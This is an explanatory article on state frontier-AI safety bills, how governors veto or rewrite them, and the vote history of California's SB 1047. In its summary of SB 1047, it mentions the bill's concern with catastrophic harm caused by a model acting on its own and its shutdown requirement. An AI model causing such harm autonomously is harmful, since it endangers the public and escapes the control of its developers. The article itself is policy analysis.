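# State votes on frontier AI bills and the governors who vetoed, rewrote or signed them

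## How state AI bills are passed, vetoed and rewritten

Several American state legislatures have passed bills that place safety duties on companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bills mostly define these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, and states can write their own unless federal action displaces state law, which is called pre-emption.

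Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to change it. All three bills had passed by seemingly overwhelming margins. Lawmakers may vote yes more readily because they expect the governor to stop or weaken the bill. Testing this expected-veto explanation requires knowing which text each vote was on, what it takes to pass a bill, and how often governors veto bills.

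### California: from committee to the governor's desk

California has an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40, and a bill can begin in either. The chamber's Rules Committee refers it to one or more policy committees, which hear witnesses and usually get the bill's author to amend it. A bill passes a committee only if a majority of all its members vote for it. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee.

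Many bills end there. The committee can place a bill on its suspense file, a holding list, by a majority of the members present and voting, and needs another such vote to remove it. By custom, the committee works through the whole list in one quick sitting before a legislative deadline. A bill that stays on the list dies without a vote of the full chamber, so most members never have to take a position on it. This account follows the California Legislature's *Relative to the Standing Rules of the Assembly* (2024), an alternative rulebook that a Republican member proposed and the Assembly tabled. Its voting rules match the ones in force word for word.

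To pass a floor vote, a bill needs a majority of all seats, which is 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. It then goes through committees and a floor vote in the other chamber. If the second chamber amends the bill, it returns to the first for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or refuse the changes. Concurrence requires the same majority and counts as the vote on final passage. The finished text must have been online for 72 hours before the final vote, unless the governor cites an emergency.

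A bill that starts in the Senate, as SB 1047 and SB 53 did, will therefore normally have three floor votes. Senators vote on an early text, Assembly members vote on an amended one, and senators vote again to concur. The two Senate votes can be months apart, and the bill may have lost some of its strongest provisions in between, so a margin quoted in a news story means little unless the reader knows which vote it came from.

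The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, though he seldom does the last. Most bills reach him together at the end of the session. In 2024 the regular session ended on 31 August, and LAist's *The 2024 California bills Gavin Newsom signed into law* (2024) counted 991 bills from the final days that he had to decide by midnight on 30 September. The deadline was 13 October in 2025 and 30 September again in 2026. During those weeks nearly every member has bills awaiting his decision, and LAist noted that this could give him leverage in a special session he had called on petrol prices. Because so many bills arrive at the end, most vetoes come after lawmakers have finished their regular work for the year.

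Lawmakers can override a veto and enact the bill with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. A bill that passes with at least that many votes in each chamber has an override-size majority, even if lawmakers never attempt an override.

### Missing votes and late votes

A bill needs a fixed number of ayes to pass, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no. If 40 Assembly members vote yes, five vote no and 35 do not vote, the bill fails by one vote. A member who dislikes a bill but does not want to offend its backers can oppose it less openly by not voting. A published tally that shows only ayes and noes will then make the chamber look more united than it was. The roll call does not show whether a member who did not vote was ill, out of the room or avoiding the question.

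On paper, the Assembly's rules for 2025–26, as published by GovBuddy, require every member in the chamber to vote on a roll call unless the house excuses them. A member who refuses is named in the Journal, and the Speaker can summon that member for public censure. A member can also ask for a "call of the Assembly" before the presiding officer announces a result. If a majority of those voting agree, the sergeant at arms locks the doors and looks for the absentees, which gives the author of a bill short of the required 41 votes time to find more.

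The same rules let members alter the record after the result is known, as long as the outcome stays the same. Until the Assembly adjourns for the day, a member who was absent can have the Chief Clerk add a vote if nobody objects. A member who did vote can change it after announcing the change to the house. The Assembly adopted these rules after it had voted on SB 1047. The rules passed by 58 votes to 19 on 2 December 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AR1* (2024). The practice is older, though, and Chris Micheli's *Frequently Asked Questions about Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (2024) described it in the same terms in January 2024.

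In one example from the 1990s, the Assembly approved a bill to protect hospital whistle-blowers by 42 to 32. After the result was announced, Assemblyman Bob Hertzberg changed his aye to an abstention. The Los Angeles Times' *Assembly's Vote-Switching at Issue* (1997) reported that this reduced the tally to 41–32, the minimum needed to pass. Hertzberg said he had voted yes by mistake in the rush. If another member had already withdrawn an aye, he could not have changed his vote, because doing so would have defeated the bill.

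Senators, by contrast, must settle their votes before the presiding officer announces the result, Micheli explains. The only exceptions are the President pro Tempore and the minority leader, who can add a vote later if their duties kept them away from the roll call and the vote doesn't change the outcome.

This difference affects how to read votes on AI bills. An Assembly member can wait until a bill has its 41 votes and then join or leave the winning side without affecting policy. Political scientists call such a vote position-taking, meaning that the member benefits from being seen on one side of an issue. The rules allow late votes, but they don't show how many ayes on a particular AI bill were cast that way. Still, a Senate tally is the better guide to where members stood when the outcome was open, and the Senate also took the final vote on SB 1047 and SB 53.

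### New York: the bill after the vote

New York's Assembly has 150 seats and its Senate has 63. Passing a bill takes a majority of all seats, as in California, which is 76 votes in the Assembly and 32 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 100 and 42. The chambers normally pass identical texts, so separate concurrence votes are rare. The process differs more from California's after both chambers have voted.

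New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill that arrives while the legislature is in session, and 30 days if it arrives afterwards. It sets no deadline for lawmakers to send the bill. According to a June 2025 explanation by MultiState, a government affairs firm, the timing depends on which chamber passed the bill first. If the Assembly did, legislative rules require delivery 10, 30 or 45 days after the Senate returns the bill, depending on the time of year. If the Senate did, as with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask to hold the bill back, and by long-standing custom it is not sent until the governor asks for it.

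The governor therefore largely controls when the ten-day clock starts. Her office usually calls for bills in batches and leaves the contested ones for the end of the year. Lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul requested it on 22 December and vetoed it. The 2026 bills were moving at a similar pace. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, reported that lawmakers had passed more than 750 bills that year and that Hochul had signed a little over 175 of them between the end of the session in June and 2 September. Supporters and opponents can thus spend six months lobbying the governor's office after a bill passes.

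Hochul can also get a bill rewritten without vetoing it. She negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders and signs the bill as passed, and the leaders then introduce a second bill that amends the new law. The second bill is called a chapter amendment, after the numbered chapters in which New York prints its session laws. The changes may be small technical fixes, or they may alter a threshold or remove much of the bill's force. The votes recorded in June were therefore on a text that the state no longer intends to apply.

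Lawmakers have no legal obligation to pass the second bill. Once the governor has signed the first, they could in principle break the agreement and keep the stronger law, but MultiState says no legislature has yet tried. Doing so would be risky because legislative leaders need the governor's signature on hundreds of bills every year, and a governor who had been cheated once could respond to the next proposed compromise with a veto.

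A governor who does not want to rely on trust can wait to sign until lawmakers have passed her changes. Hochul chose this safer order for the Medical Aid in Dying Act, which lets some terminally ill patients end their lives with a doctor's help. City & State's *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) reported that December that the original bill would lapse and she would sign a new one once lawmakers had passed it with her changes. With the RAISE Act, she proposed a total rewrite but then followed the usual order and signed first.

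Illinois is the third state with a frontier bill. Most bills there need 60 of 118 votes in the House and 30 of 59 in the Senate. Lawmakers then have 30 days to send a passed bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign it, veto it or return it with specific changes. Lawmakers can accept those changes by a majority of all members, or keep their own text with a three-fifths vote, which is 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate.

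### How often governors veto, and how often lawmakers override

Newsom's record is now complete, since he leaves office in January 2027. The table's counts for 2019 to 2025 come from Micheli's *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025). The 2026 counts come from KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026), and their sum matches the 1,160 bills in CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). The percentages are calculated from these counts.

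| Year | Bills received | Signed | Vetoed | Share vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 870 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 372 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 770 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 997 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 890 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 1,017 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 794 | 123 | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 1,160 | 1,040 | 120 | 10.3% |
| All years | 7,801 | 6,750 | 1,051 | 13.5% |

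Newsom's veto record is fairly mild by California's standards. Capitol Weekly puts the state's average veto rate over 42 years at 17.4 per cent, with a low of 1 per cent in Jerry Brown's first period as governor and a high of 35 per cent under Arnold Schwarzenegger. A lawmaker who assumed that Newsom would veto a typical bill would have been wrong about six times in seven. His general habits therefore cannot support the expected-veto explanation, which requires that lawmakers had some sign before the vote that a particular bill was in trouble.

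Newsom vetoed a larger share of bills after the 2024 session closed than before. He vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on after the close, about 18 per cent according to CalMatters (2024). His total for the year was 189, so he had vetoed about six of the 200 or so bills he acted on earlier. Contested bills tend to pass late, so a contested AI bill was probably more likely to be vetoed than the yearly average suggests.

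The 2026 figure is low even though lawmakers stopped a smaller share of bills than usual. Micheli, who teaches at the McGeorge School of Law, told CBS News in *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) that 63 per cent of the bills introduced that session reached the governor, against an average of about 45 per cent over three decades. The governor did not make up for the difference with more vetoes.

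New York lawmakers passed 856 bills in 2025. By 22 December Hochul had signed 713 and vetoed 140, or about 16 per cent, according to City & State. MultiState estimates that she has used chapter amendments, which change a bill after it is signed, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors. If both rates hold in a typical year, around three bills in ten are either vetoed or amended this way, though this total is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

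Prominent bills look much more likely to be rewritten. City & State listed six notable measures that Hochul had signed or agreed to sign in 2025, including the RAISE Act, and she had negotiated changes to all six. Journalists chose these bills for their controversy, so they are not a random sample, but they are the right comparison for an AI safety bill that large companies oppose. An Albany lawmaker who voted for such a bill in June had good reason to expect its text to change by Christmas.

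Legislators rarely override vetoes in either state. California's Legislature last did so in 1979, according to CalMatters, and accounts of New York politics usually date the last override there to 2006, under Governor George Pataki. New York lawmakers have repeatedly passed the Grieving Families Act, which would let relatives sue for emotional harm after a wrongful death, but they have not overridden Hochul, who vetoed it for the fourth year running in 2025. In California, Democrats have enough seats to override a veto, with more than two thirds of both chambers, but they would have to publicly defy a governor of their own party while he still had their other bills to sign.

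## Why lawmakers might vote for a bill they expect the governor to stop

A lawmaker who dislikes a bill can vote no, withhold a vote, or vote yes and leave the bill to the governor. According to the expected-veto explanation, some of the yes votes on AI bills came from members who would have voted no, or not voted, if they had thought the same text would become law. The explanation applies only to members who dislike the policy, have some reason before the vote to think the governor will stop or weaken this particular bill, and vote differently because of that belief. It doesn't cover members who like the bill and also expect a veto, or those who would have followed their party whatever the governor did.

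The idea rests on an older argument that lawmakers can gain from votes that change nothing. Its standard source is David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), which Gray and Jenkins (2022) quote at length in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*. Mayhew argued that a member of Congress wins elections by making pleasing statements, whether or not pleasing results follow, and that "the position itself is the political commodity". Voters and donors can see a vote immediately, while the effects of a law are distant and uncertain. *Laws and Roll Calls* (2008) compared federal laws that had a recorded vote with laws that did not, and suggests that legislators also use recorded votes to position themselves before elections when it is hard to claim credit for a law.

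### A member's choice in numbers

Suppose that voting yes brings a member a net political gain of *g*, counting the reactions of voters, donors, activists and colleagues. If the bill takes effect as written, the member suffers a policy loss of *L*. Let *p* be the chance that it does take effect as written. The member then votes yes when

*g* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / *L*.

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, the member votes yes whenever *p* is below 0.4. If the governor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the bill, *p* is 0.2 and the expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain, so the member votes yes. If the governor will probably sign the same bill and *p* is 0.7, the expected loss is 3.5 and the member votes no, despite having the same opinion of the bill.

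If the member estimated *p* from Newsom's average record alone, it would be about 0.86, and the member would vote no. A public warning from the governor, or a letter from one of his departments opposing the bill, could lower the estimate considerably.

Governors can also rewrite bills, so a member's expected loss must include the loss from a rewritten version. Suppose the bill has a 30 per cent chance of taking effect as written, a 50 per cent chance of a rewrite and a 20 per cent chance of a veto. If the member would lose only 0.5 from the rewritten version, the expected loss is 1.5 from the original plus 0.25 from the rewrite, or 1.75, and the member votes yes. If the member would lose 2 from the rewritten version, the total is 2.5 and the member votes no. In New York, where rewrites are common, lawmakers' guesses about what a rewrite will contain may therefore matter as much as the chance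 of a veto.

The gain from a yes vote depends on what the member would otherwise do. California lawmakers can also decline to vote. If that preserves most of a colleague's goodwill, a yes vote might be worth only 0.5 more than not voting, which would lower the threshold for *p* from 0.4 to 0.1. The member would then have to be at least 90 per cent sure that the governor would step in. This is a good reason to doubt the explanation in California, where a member who dislikes a bill can avoid a quarrel more safely by not voting.

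Even where the mechanism works, it may change only the margin. In a hypothetical chamber of 80, 45 members like a bill and 15 will oppose it regardless. The other 20 dislike it but would gain from voting yes, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When *p* is 0.2, 16 of the 20 vote yes and the bill gets 61 votes. When *p* is 0.8, only four do and it gets 49. The expected veto adds 12 votes and lifts the bill above the 54 needed for an override, but the bill would have passed without them.

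### Vetoes as bargaining and vetoes as theatre

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) treats a bill as an offer that an executive can only accept or refuse. *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) describes the basic game, in which Congress passes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and after a veto the old law stays in force unless enough members vote to override. There are no vetoes in this game if each side knows what the other will accept, because Congress has no reason to pass a bill that is bound to fail. Cameron attributed real vetoes to lawmakers' uncertainty about how much the president will tolerate. They sometimes ask for too much, and after the veto they may try a milder bill.

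Under this theory, lawmakers who intend to beat a veto should win about two thirds of the votes and little more, because a much larger majority means they made more concessions than they needed to. The theory therefore does not easily explain why a hugely popular bill would end in a veto, or why lawmakers would attempt an override with no hope of success. Cameron and Gibson counted 167 presidential vetoes between 1975 and 2018. Congress tried to override 90 of them and succeeded 28 times. Of the 40 attempts that failed in the House, 24 fell short by more than a tenth of the votes required. Cameron and Gibson think many such votes are signals to activists and donors, who want proof that the politicians they support would deliver the policy if given the chance.

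In *The Politics of Blame*, Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty (2000) model Congress and the president negotiating while voters watch. The two sides understand each other perfectly, but the voters are unsure what the president wants. Congress can therefore gain by passing an attractive bill that it knows the president will veto, because the veto makes him look worse than a compromise would have. The published version (2001) concludes that an uninformed audience can lead two fully informed negotiators to an outcome that leaves both worse off than an available deal. It also tests the model's prediction that a president's approval should fall after a veto.

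In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, John Gilmour, a political scientist at the College of William & Mary, tested the two theories against each other. He read newspaper reports from when Congress passed each vetoed bill to see whether observers already expected a veto. The study covered six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber. Reporters treated the veto as certain for 30 of the bills, the president had threatened to veto another 17, and his intentions were unclear for only 13. Excluding minor bills, about 60 per cent of the vetoed bills had no reasonable chance of becoming law when they passed.

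To check whether presidents might have been bluffing, Gilmour also looked at 86 important bills that became law. Reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one had passed under a veto threat. Lawmakers could evidently tell which bills would be vetoed. Gilmour judged that more than a third of the non-minor vetoes were staged to embarrass the president, although Cameron, using stricter criteria, had found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992.

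These findings show that legislatures pass bills they know will be vetoed, but the members who vote yes may still support them. In 1992, Democrats in Congress wanted family leave both as a policy and as an election issue. They sent President George H. W. Bush a family leave bill that he was sure to veto, and used the veto against him in the election. After Democrats regained the presidency, they quickly passed family leave into law.

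The blame game also fits California and New York poorly. Democrats control both the legislature and the governor's office there, and their leaders have little reason to embarrass a governor of their own party. Vetoes are still common under one-party control. MultiState reported in June 2026 that the states with the highest veto rates weren't the ones with divided government. Signalling to activists, unions and donors is a more plausible motive in a one-party state, since those groups can oppose a member in a primary. If the governor vetoes the bill, its supporters blame the governor and still credit the member for voting yes.

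### What happens when the veto threat disappears

The ideal test would have the same members vote on the same text twice, once when a veto was certain and once when a signature was likely. Congress came close to this with the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law. In 2015 Republicans passed a partial repeal, which Obama vetoed. In July 2017, with Donald Trump in the White House, the Senate rejected what KQED (2017) called "nearly identical legislation" by 55 to 45. Seven Republicans voted no, six of whom had voted for the 2015 bill (Fortune, 2017). If those six had voted yes again, the repeal would have had a majority of 51 to 49.

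This is the best single piece of evidence for the expected-veto explanation, but the change of president isn't the only possible reason senators switched. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that more than 30 million people would lose their insurance under repeal without a replacement, and PBS described the estimate as a key factor in driving Republican senators away. In the model, such a forecast raises *L* and the change of president raises *p*, and each strengthens the effect of the other because a forecast of harm matters more to a member when the law might take effect. Still, 45 Republicans voted for repeal when it could have become law. The few who switched decided the outcome only because the Senate was so evenly split.

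A wider comparison found much less change. Gray and Jenkins identified 582 final-passage votes during the Obama presidency in which the bill had a credible chance of becoming law. They judged this by facts known beforehand, such as whether enough members of the minority party had backed the bill in the other chamber. They then placed every member on a left–right scale twice, once using these votes and once using all other roll calls from the period. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97. Senate Republicans were the exception, looking more united when policy was not at stake than when it was. Gray and Jenkins repeated the exercise for the Eisenhower years, when both parties were more mixed, and found broadly the same pattern with somewhat larger differences.

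If expected vetoes regularly turned opponents into supporters, the scores would probably move more than that. But the method estimates where members stand relative to one another and gives each roll call its own baseline level of support. If nearly everyone became a little more willing to vote yes on a doomed bill, the baseline could account for most of the change and the scores would hardly move. The votes without a credible chance also included procedural motions and amendments, not just bills heading for a veto. The finding is good evidence that members don't adopt different ideologies for symbolic votes, but weaker evidence about whether a particular bill would have lost ten votes without an expected veto.

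California's votes on single-payer health care, under which the state would insure everyone, are a partial test of this explanation. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, twice vetoed such a bill. Healthcare-NOW's *Why Did Single-Payer Health Care Fail in California?*, written by campaigners for the policy, called it "an easy vote for Democrats certain of the governor's veto". In January 2012, under a Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, the latest version, SB 810, got only 19 of the 21 votes it needed in the Senate. LegiScan's *Votes* page for the bill records 15 noes and six members who cast no vote. In *Message from Senator Leno on California Single-Payer Setback*, Mark Leno, the bill's author, said that several members who had supported the legislation before would not do so this time.

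Too much else had changed for this fall in support to confirm the prediction. Congress had passed its own health reform in 2010, and some Democrats did not want to appear to abandon it. California also had a huge deficit. Brown had not endorsed the bill, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Darrell Steinberg, told the Los Angeles Times (2012) that he saw no reasonable prospect of a single-payer bill being signed in the short term. So *p* had probably risen by less than the change of governor suggests.

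An earlier case does not fit the simple version of the theory, in which lawmakers can safely vote for a bill they expect the governor to veto. In 2010 the California Senate had passed a single-payer bill that Governor Schwarzenegger was almost certain to veto again, but Assembly Speaker John Pérez never brought it to the floor. McCanne (2010), in *Democrats Block California Single Payer Bill*, argued that Pérez was protecting Democrats, who feared a backlash from opponents of federal health reform if they voted yes and from their own base if they voted no. Pérez's office told California Healthline that time had run out. If McCanne was right, some members would have gained nothing politically from a yes vote, or even lost support, and the near certainty of a veto would not have changed that.

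### Other reasons for a lopsided vote

Lawmakers may also vote for such a bill because they support it. They may want AI companies to publish safety plans and think the bill is a good way to require them. Their voters may want the same, in which case the vote also helps them politically. No one can tell from a roll call how much each motive mattered.

Leaders and committees also decide which bills reach the floor. Of the 2,403 bills that died in one two-year session in California, only 25 failed because a majority voted no, according to a CalMatters analysis published in the Santa Barbara Independent. Most of the rest died on procedural grounds, such as missing a deadline. Bills that get a floor vote have already been through this selection, so most would pass comfortably even if lawmakers didn't consider what the governor might do.

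Democrats in the California legislature hardly ever vote against a bill that reaches the floor. CalMatters examined more than a million votes that sitting lawmakers had cast since 2017, in committee and on the floor. Democrats voted against bills less than 1 per cent of the time and had no vote recorded 4.5 per cent of the time. Republicans voted against bills 21 per cent of the time and had no vote recorded about 12 per cent of the time. Of the 94 Democrats, 38 had voted no 20 times or fewer, although each had had thousands of chances to do so.

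The pattern continued in 2025, when the average Democratic legislator in California voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities, missed close to 100 votes and voted "aye" 95 per cent of the time, according to CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*. At least 22 bills failed that year because too many members did not vote. These figures cover only California, and New York's legislators may be more willing to vote "no".

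Deference to the bill's author and to the party explains many votes for bills that lawmakers expect the governor to stop. Former lawmakers and Capitol insiders told CalMatters that members see a no vote as an insult and may retaliate against the colleague who cast it. In 2023 Jasmeet Bains cast the only Democratic vote against Newsom's bill to penalise oil companies for high petrol prices, and Democrats briefly removed her from a committee. But Anamarie Ávila Farías, who voted no 41 times in 2025, more than any other Democrat, said she had suffered no retaliation so far.

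Members who don't want to give offence withhold their votes. Bill Essayli, a Republican, called not voting "a polite 'no'", and Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assemblyman, said it could also be an invitation for the bill's author to offer something. Bains said she usually withholds her vote when she dislikes the current text but thinks the author can still fix it. Under the expected-veto explanation, members in a similar position vote yes instead. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that politicians may also think a missing vote is harder to use in a campaign advertisement than a no, though he considered this shortsighted.

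A member may also vote for a bill they dislike because one vote rarely decides the outcome. If the member has only a 10 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected loss from voting yes is at most a tenth of 5, or 0.5, even when the governor is certain to sign. A gain of 2 outweighs that loss. The member is voting insincerely because of the size of the majority, and would vote the same way if the governor were friendlier to the bill.

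The bill may also have lost its most disputed parts before the final vote, so members who objected to earlier versions can vote yes. Opponents may also save their effort for the governor, because to defeat a popular bill in the legislature they would have to persuade dozens of members, whereas one person can veto it. If a company's lobbyists make only a token effort before passage, members hear few objections and the bill passes easily. The possibility of a veto then affects the vote by changing what lobbyists do, even though lawmakers may never think about it.

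### How little a wide margin shows

The California figures give a rough idea of an ordinary vote. Democrats held 90 of the 120 seats in 2025 and voted aye 95 per cent of the time, which gives about 85 ayes, or 71 per cent of all seats. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, even without Republican votes. Republicans voted no 22 per cent of the time and missed nearly 400 votes each, so if they had about as many chances to vote as Democrats, they voted aye roughly 60 per cent of the time. Adding them brings the typical vote to around 86 per cent of seats. The calculation mixes committee and floor votes, but it would have to be far off for two-thirds majorities to be unusual.

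Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount by which to change a belief after new evidence, shows what follows. Say that before seeing the tally, an observer puts the chance that an expected veto inflated the vote on some AI bill at 30 per cent. Suppose an inflated vote has a 95 per cent chance of reaching override size. Since most bills do well anyway, suppose that a vote without any inflation has an 85 per cent chance. After seeing an override-size majority, the observer should believe in inflation with probability

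(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32.

The wide margin has moved the estimate from 30 to 32 per cent. In a legislature where contested bills normally pass narrowly and only 20 per cent of ordinary votes reach override size, the same tally would raise the estimate to 0.285 / 0.425, or about 67 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. A wide margin is also poor evidence of sincere support, because a bill that many members privately dislike can get one too.

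Missing Democratic votes are more informative because they are rarer. In an Assembly with 60 Democrats, a rate of 4.5 per cent would leave about three without a recorded vote on an average bill. If 15 had no recorded vote on an AI bill, ordinary absence would be unlikely to explain it, unless the vote came on a chaotic day. Robert Garcia, a Democrat who tries to vote on everything, missed 25 votes on the last day of the 2025 session after mixing up his schedule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan missed 299 that year and said that excused absences accounted for more than 200, many of them while she was discussing AI with policy leaders.

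### Predictions, and the trouble with comparing bills

If some lawmakers vote for a bill only because they expect a veto, support for the same text should fall as the governor becomes more likely to sign it. Members who never wanted the law should let a veto stand even when they have the votes to override it, and they should accept a weaker version without resisting. The table compares the predictions about signing and weakening with those of rival explanations.

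| Reason for the yes votes | Signature becomes likelier, same text | Governor weakens the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expected veto | Support falls | Reluctant supporters welcome it |
| Sincere support | Support holds | Supporters object, unless they fear a veto |
| Leaders' choice of bills | Support holds | Members pass what leaders agree |
| Deference to author and party | Support holds while they back the bill | Members follow the author |
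| One vote rarely decides | Support holds while the margin is wide | Members have little reason to fight |
| Text already weakened | Support holds | Less remains to fight over |
| Opponents wait for the governor | Support may fall as lobbying moves to lawmakers | Opponents get what they asked for |

The override test is the weakest. California's lawmakers override vetoes so rarely that they would almost certainly let one stand even if they had wanted the bill to become law. The lack of an override attempt is therefore very weak evidence that they voted for the bill because they expected a veto, though a serious attempt would be strong evidence against that explanation. Acceptance of a weaker text is only slightly more informative, because sincere supporters may also prefer a weaker law to a veto. It would be better evidence if members had a realistic chance to keep the strong text and chose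 not to.

The best of the three tests is whether support falls as the governor becomes more likely to sign, although a change in lobbying could also cause such a fall. If companies expect the governor to sign, they have good reason to lobby lawmakers earlier, and members may switch their votes because of new pressure or new arguments. The dates of opposition letters, advertising and meetings would help to tell the two explanations apart.

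The harder problem is that bill authors seldom hold the text fixed. An author who wants a signature usually gives the governor some of what he wants, so the bills most likely to become law also tend to be weaker. Suppose the member who gains 2 from voting yes would lose 5 if a strong bill became law. The bill has a 20 per cent chance, so the expected loss is 1. A milder bill the next year would bring a loss of 1.5 and has a 90 per cent chance, for an expected loss of 1.35. The member votes yes both times. No vote takes place on a strong bill with a 90 per cent chance, which the member would have opposed because the expected loss would have been 4.5.

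Comparing the two roll calls would therefore show steady support and seem to refute the explanation, even though this member relied on the veto the first time. Cameron's theory also predicts more yes votes when lawmakers concede something to the executive and pass a vetoed bill again. Vote counts on a milder successor bill can't settle whether lawmakers meant their votes on the original.

Lawmakers' votes may also affect the veto, since a governor may be more willing to veto a bill that his own party supports only half-heartedly. Comparing votes on the same bill over time gives more useful evidence. If a governor signals opposition between two votes on nearly the same text and support rises, the expected-veto explanation becomes more likely. If support falls after the signal, members are more likely to be following the governor's lead than relying on him to stop the bill.

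## California's SB 1047: a narrowing vote and a veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Lawmakers amended the bill ten times over the next six and a half months. The August amendments removed several provisions that companies had fought, but far more members opposed the bill at the end than at the start.

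### What the bill required

The bill regulated developers of "covered models". In June it defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June. A model also counted if a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The staff wrote that no model so advanced was yet known to exist.

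The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious or violent felony.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. The protocol had to specify the tests that would show whether the model was too dangerous and the conditions under which the developer would shut it down. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, and the committee's staff assured open-source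 developers that those copies would contain no permanent kill switch.

After training a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations.

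The attorney general would enforce these duties in court. Under the June text, penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The committee's staff considered the duties light, since they broadly matched what the companies said they already did. But the industry argued that the testing and enforcement rules would cripple fast-moving firms and discourage developers from sharing code, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

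### What changed between June and August

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. The version the Senate passed in May had a "limited duty exemption", which spared developers most of the duties if they could show that a model lacked dangerous abilities. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June and required audits from 2028. The final text brought the audits forward to 2026 and made them annual. It also let employees complain to the Labor Commissioner as well as the attorney general.

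The oversight body changed repeatedly. Wiener had planned to put a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, but the June amendments moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would appoint the other two. The Division would review developers' yearly certificates, accredit auditors, publish anonymised safety reports and charge fees to cover its costs. From 2027, it would update the computing thresholds that defined a covered model.

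In August Wiener dropped the Division and kept the Board. Under the final version, as summarised in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Government Operations Agency would update the definition of a covered model with the Board's approval. Developers would send their statements of compliance and incident reports to the attorney general, and the state would no longer have a specialist office to read them. One backer told CalMatters that losing the Division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass.

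Wiener's other concessions that month included removing the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state and changing the legal standard for developers, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* reported. The June text had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American law that depends on how carefully a company behaved. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, he also gave up the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The attorney general could still act against an imminent threat to public safety.

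A new threshold exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Wiener was responding partly to Anthropic, an AI company that had proposed several amendments and became more supportive once he adopted some of them. Ghaffary (2024) gives this account in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*.

Even after the amendments, the bill required a shutdown capability and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gary Marcus, a scientist and industry critic, told KQED that the changes had watered the bill down until its value was mainly symbolic. That view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's continued opposition.

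### Three floor votes on two texts

Senators passed the text of 16 May. Both August votes were on the text of 22 August, after Wiener's concessions.

| | Senate, 21 May | Assembly, 28 August | Senate, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayes | 32 | 48 | 30 |
| Noes | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| No vote recorded | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Ayes needed to pass | 21 | 41 | 21 |
| Ayes needed to override a veto | 27 | 54 | 27 |

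Opposition grew in committee too. The bill cleared three Senate committees with no votes against it. In the Assembly, it passed the privacy committee 8 to 0 on 18 June, the Judiciary Committee 9 to 1 on 2 July and the Appropriations Committee 11 to 3 on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.
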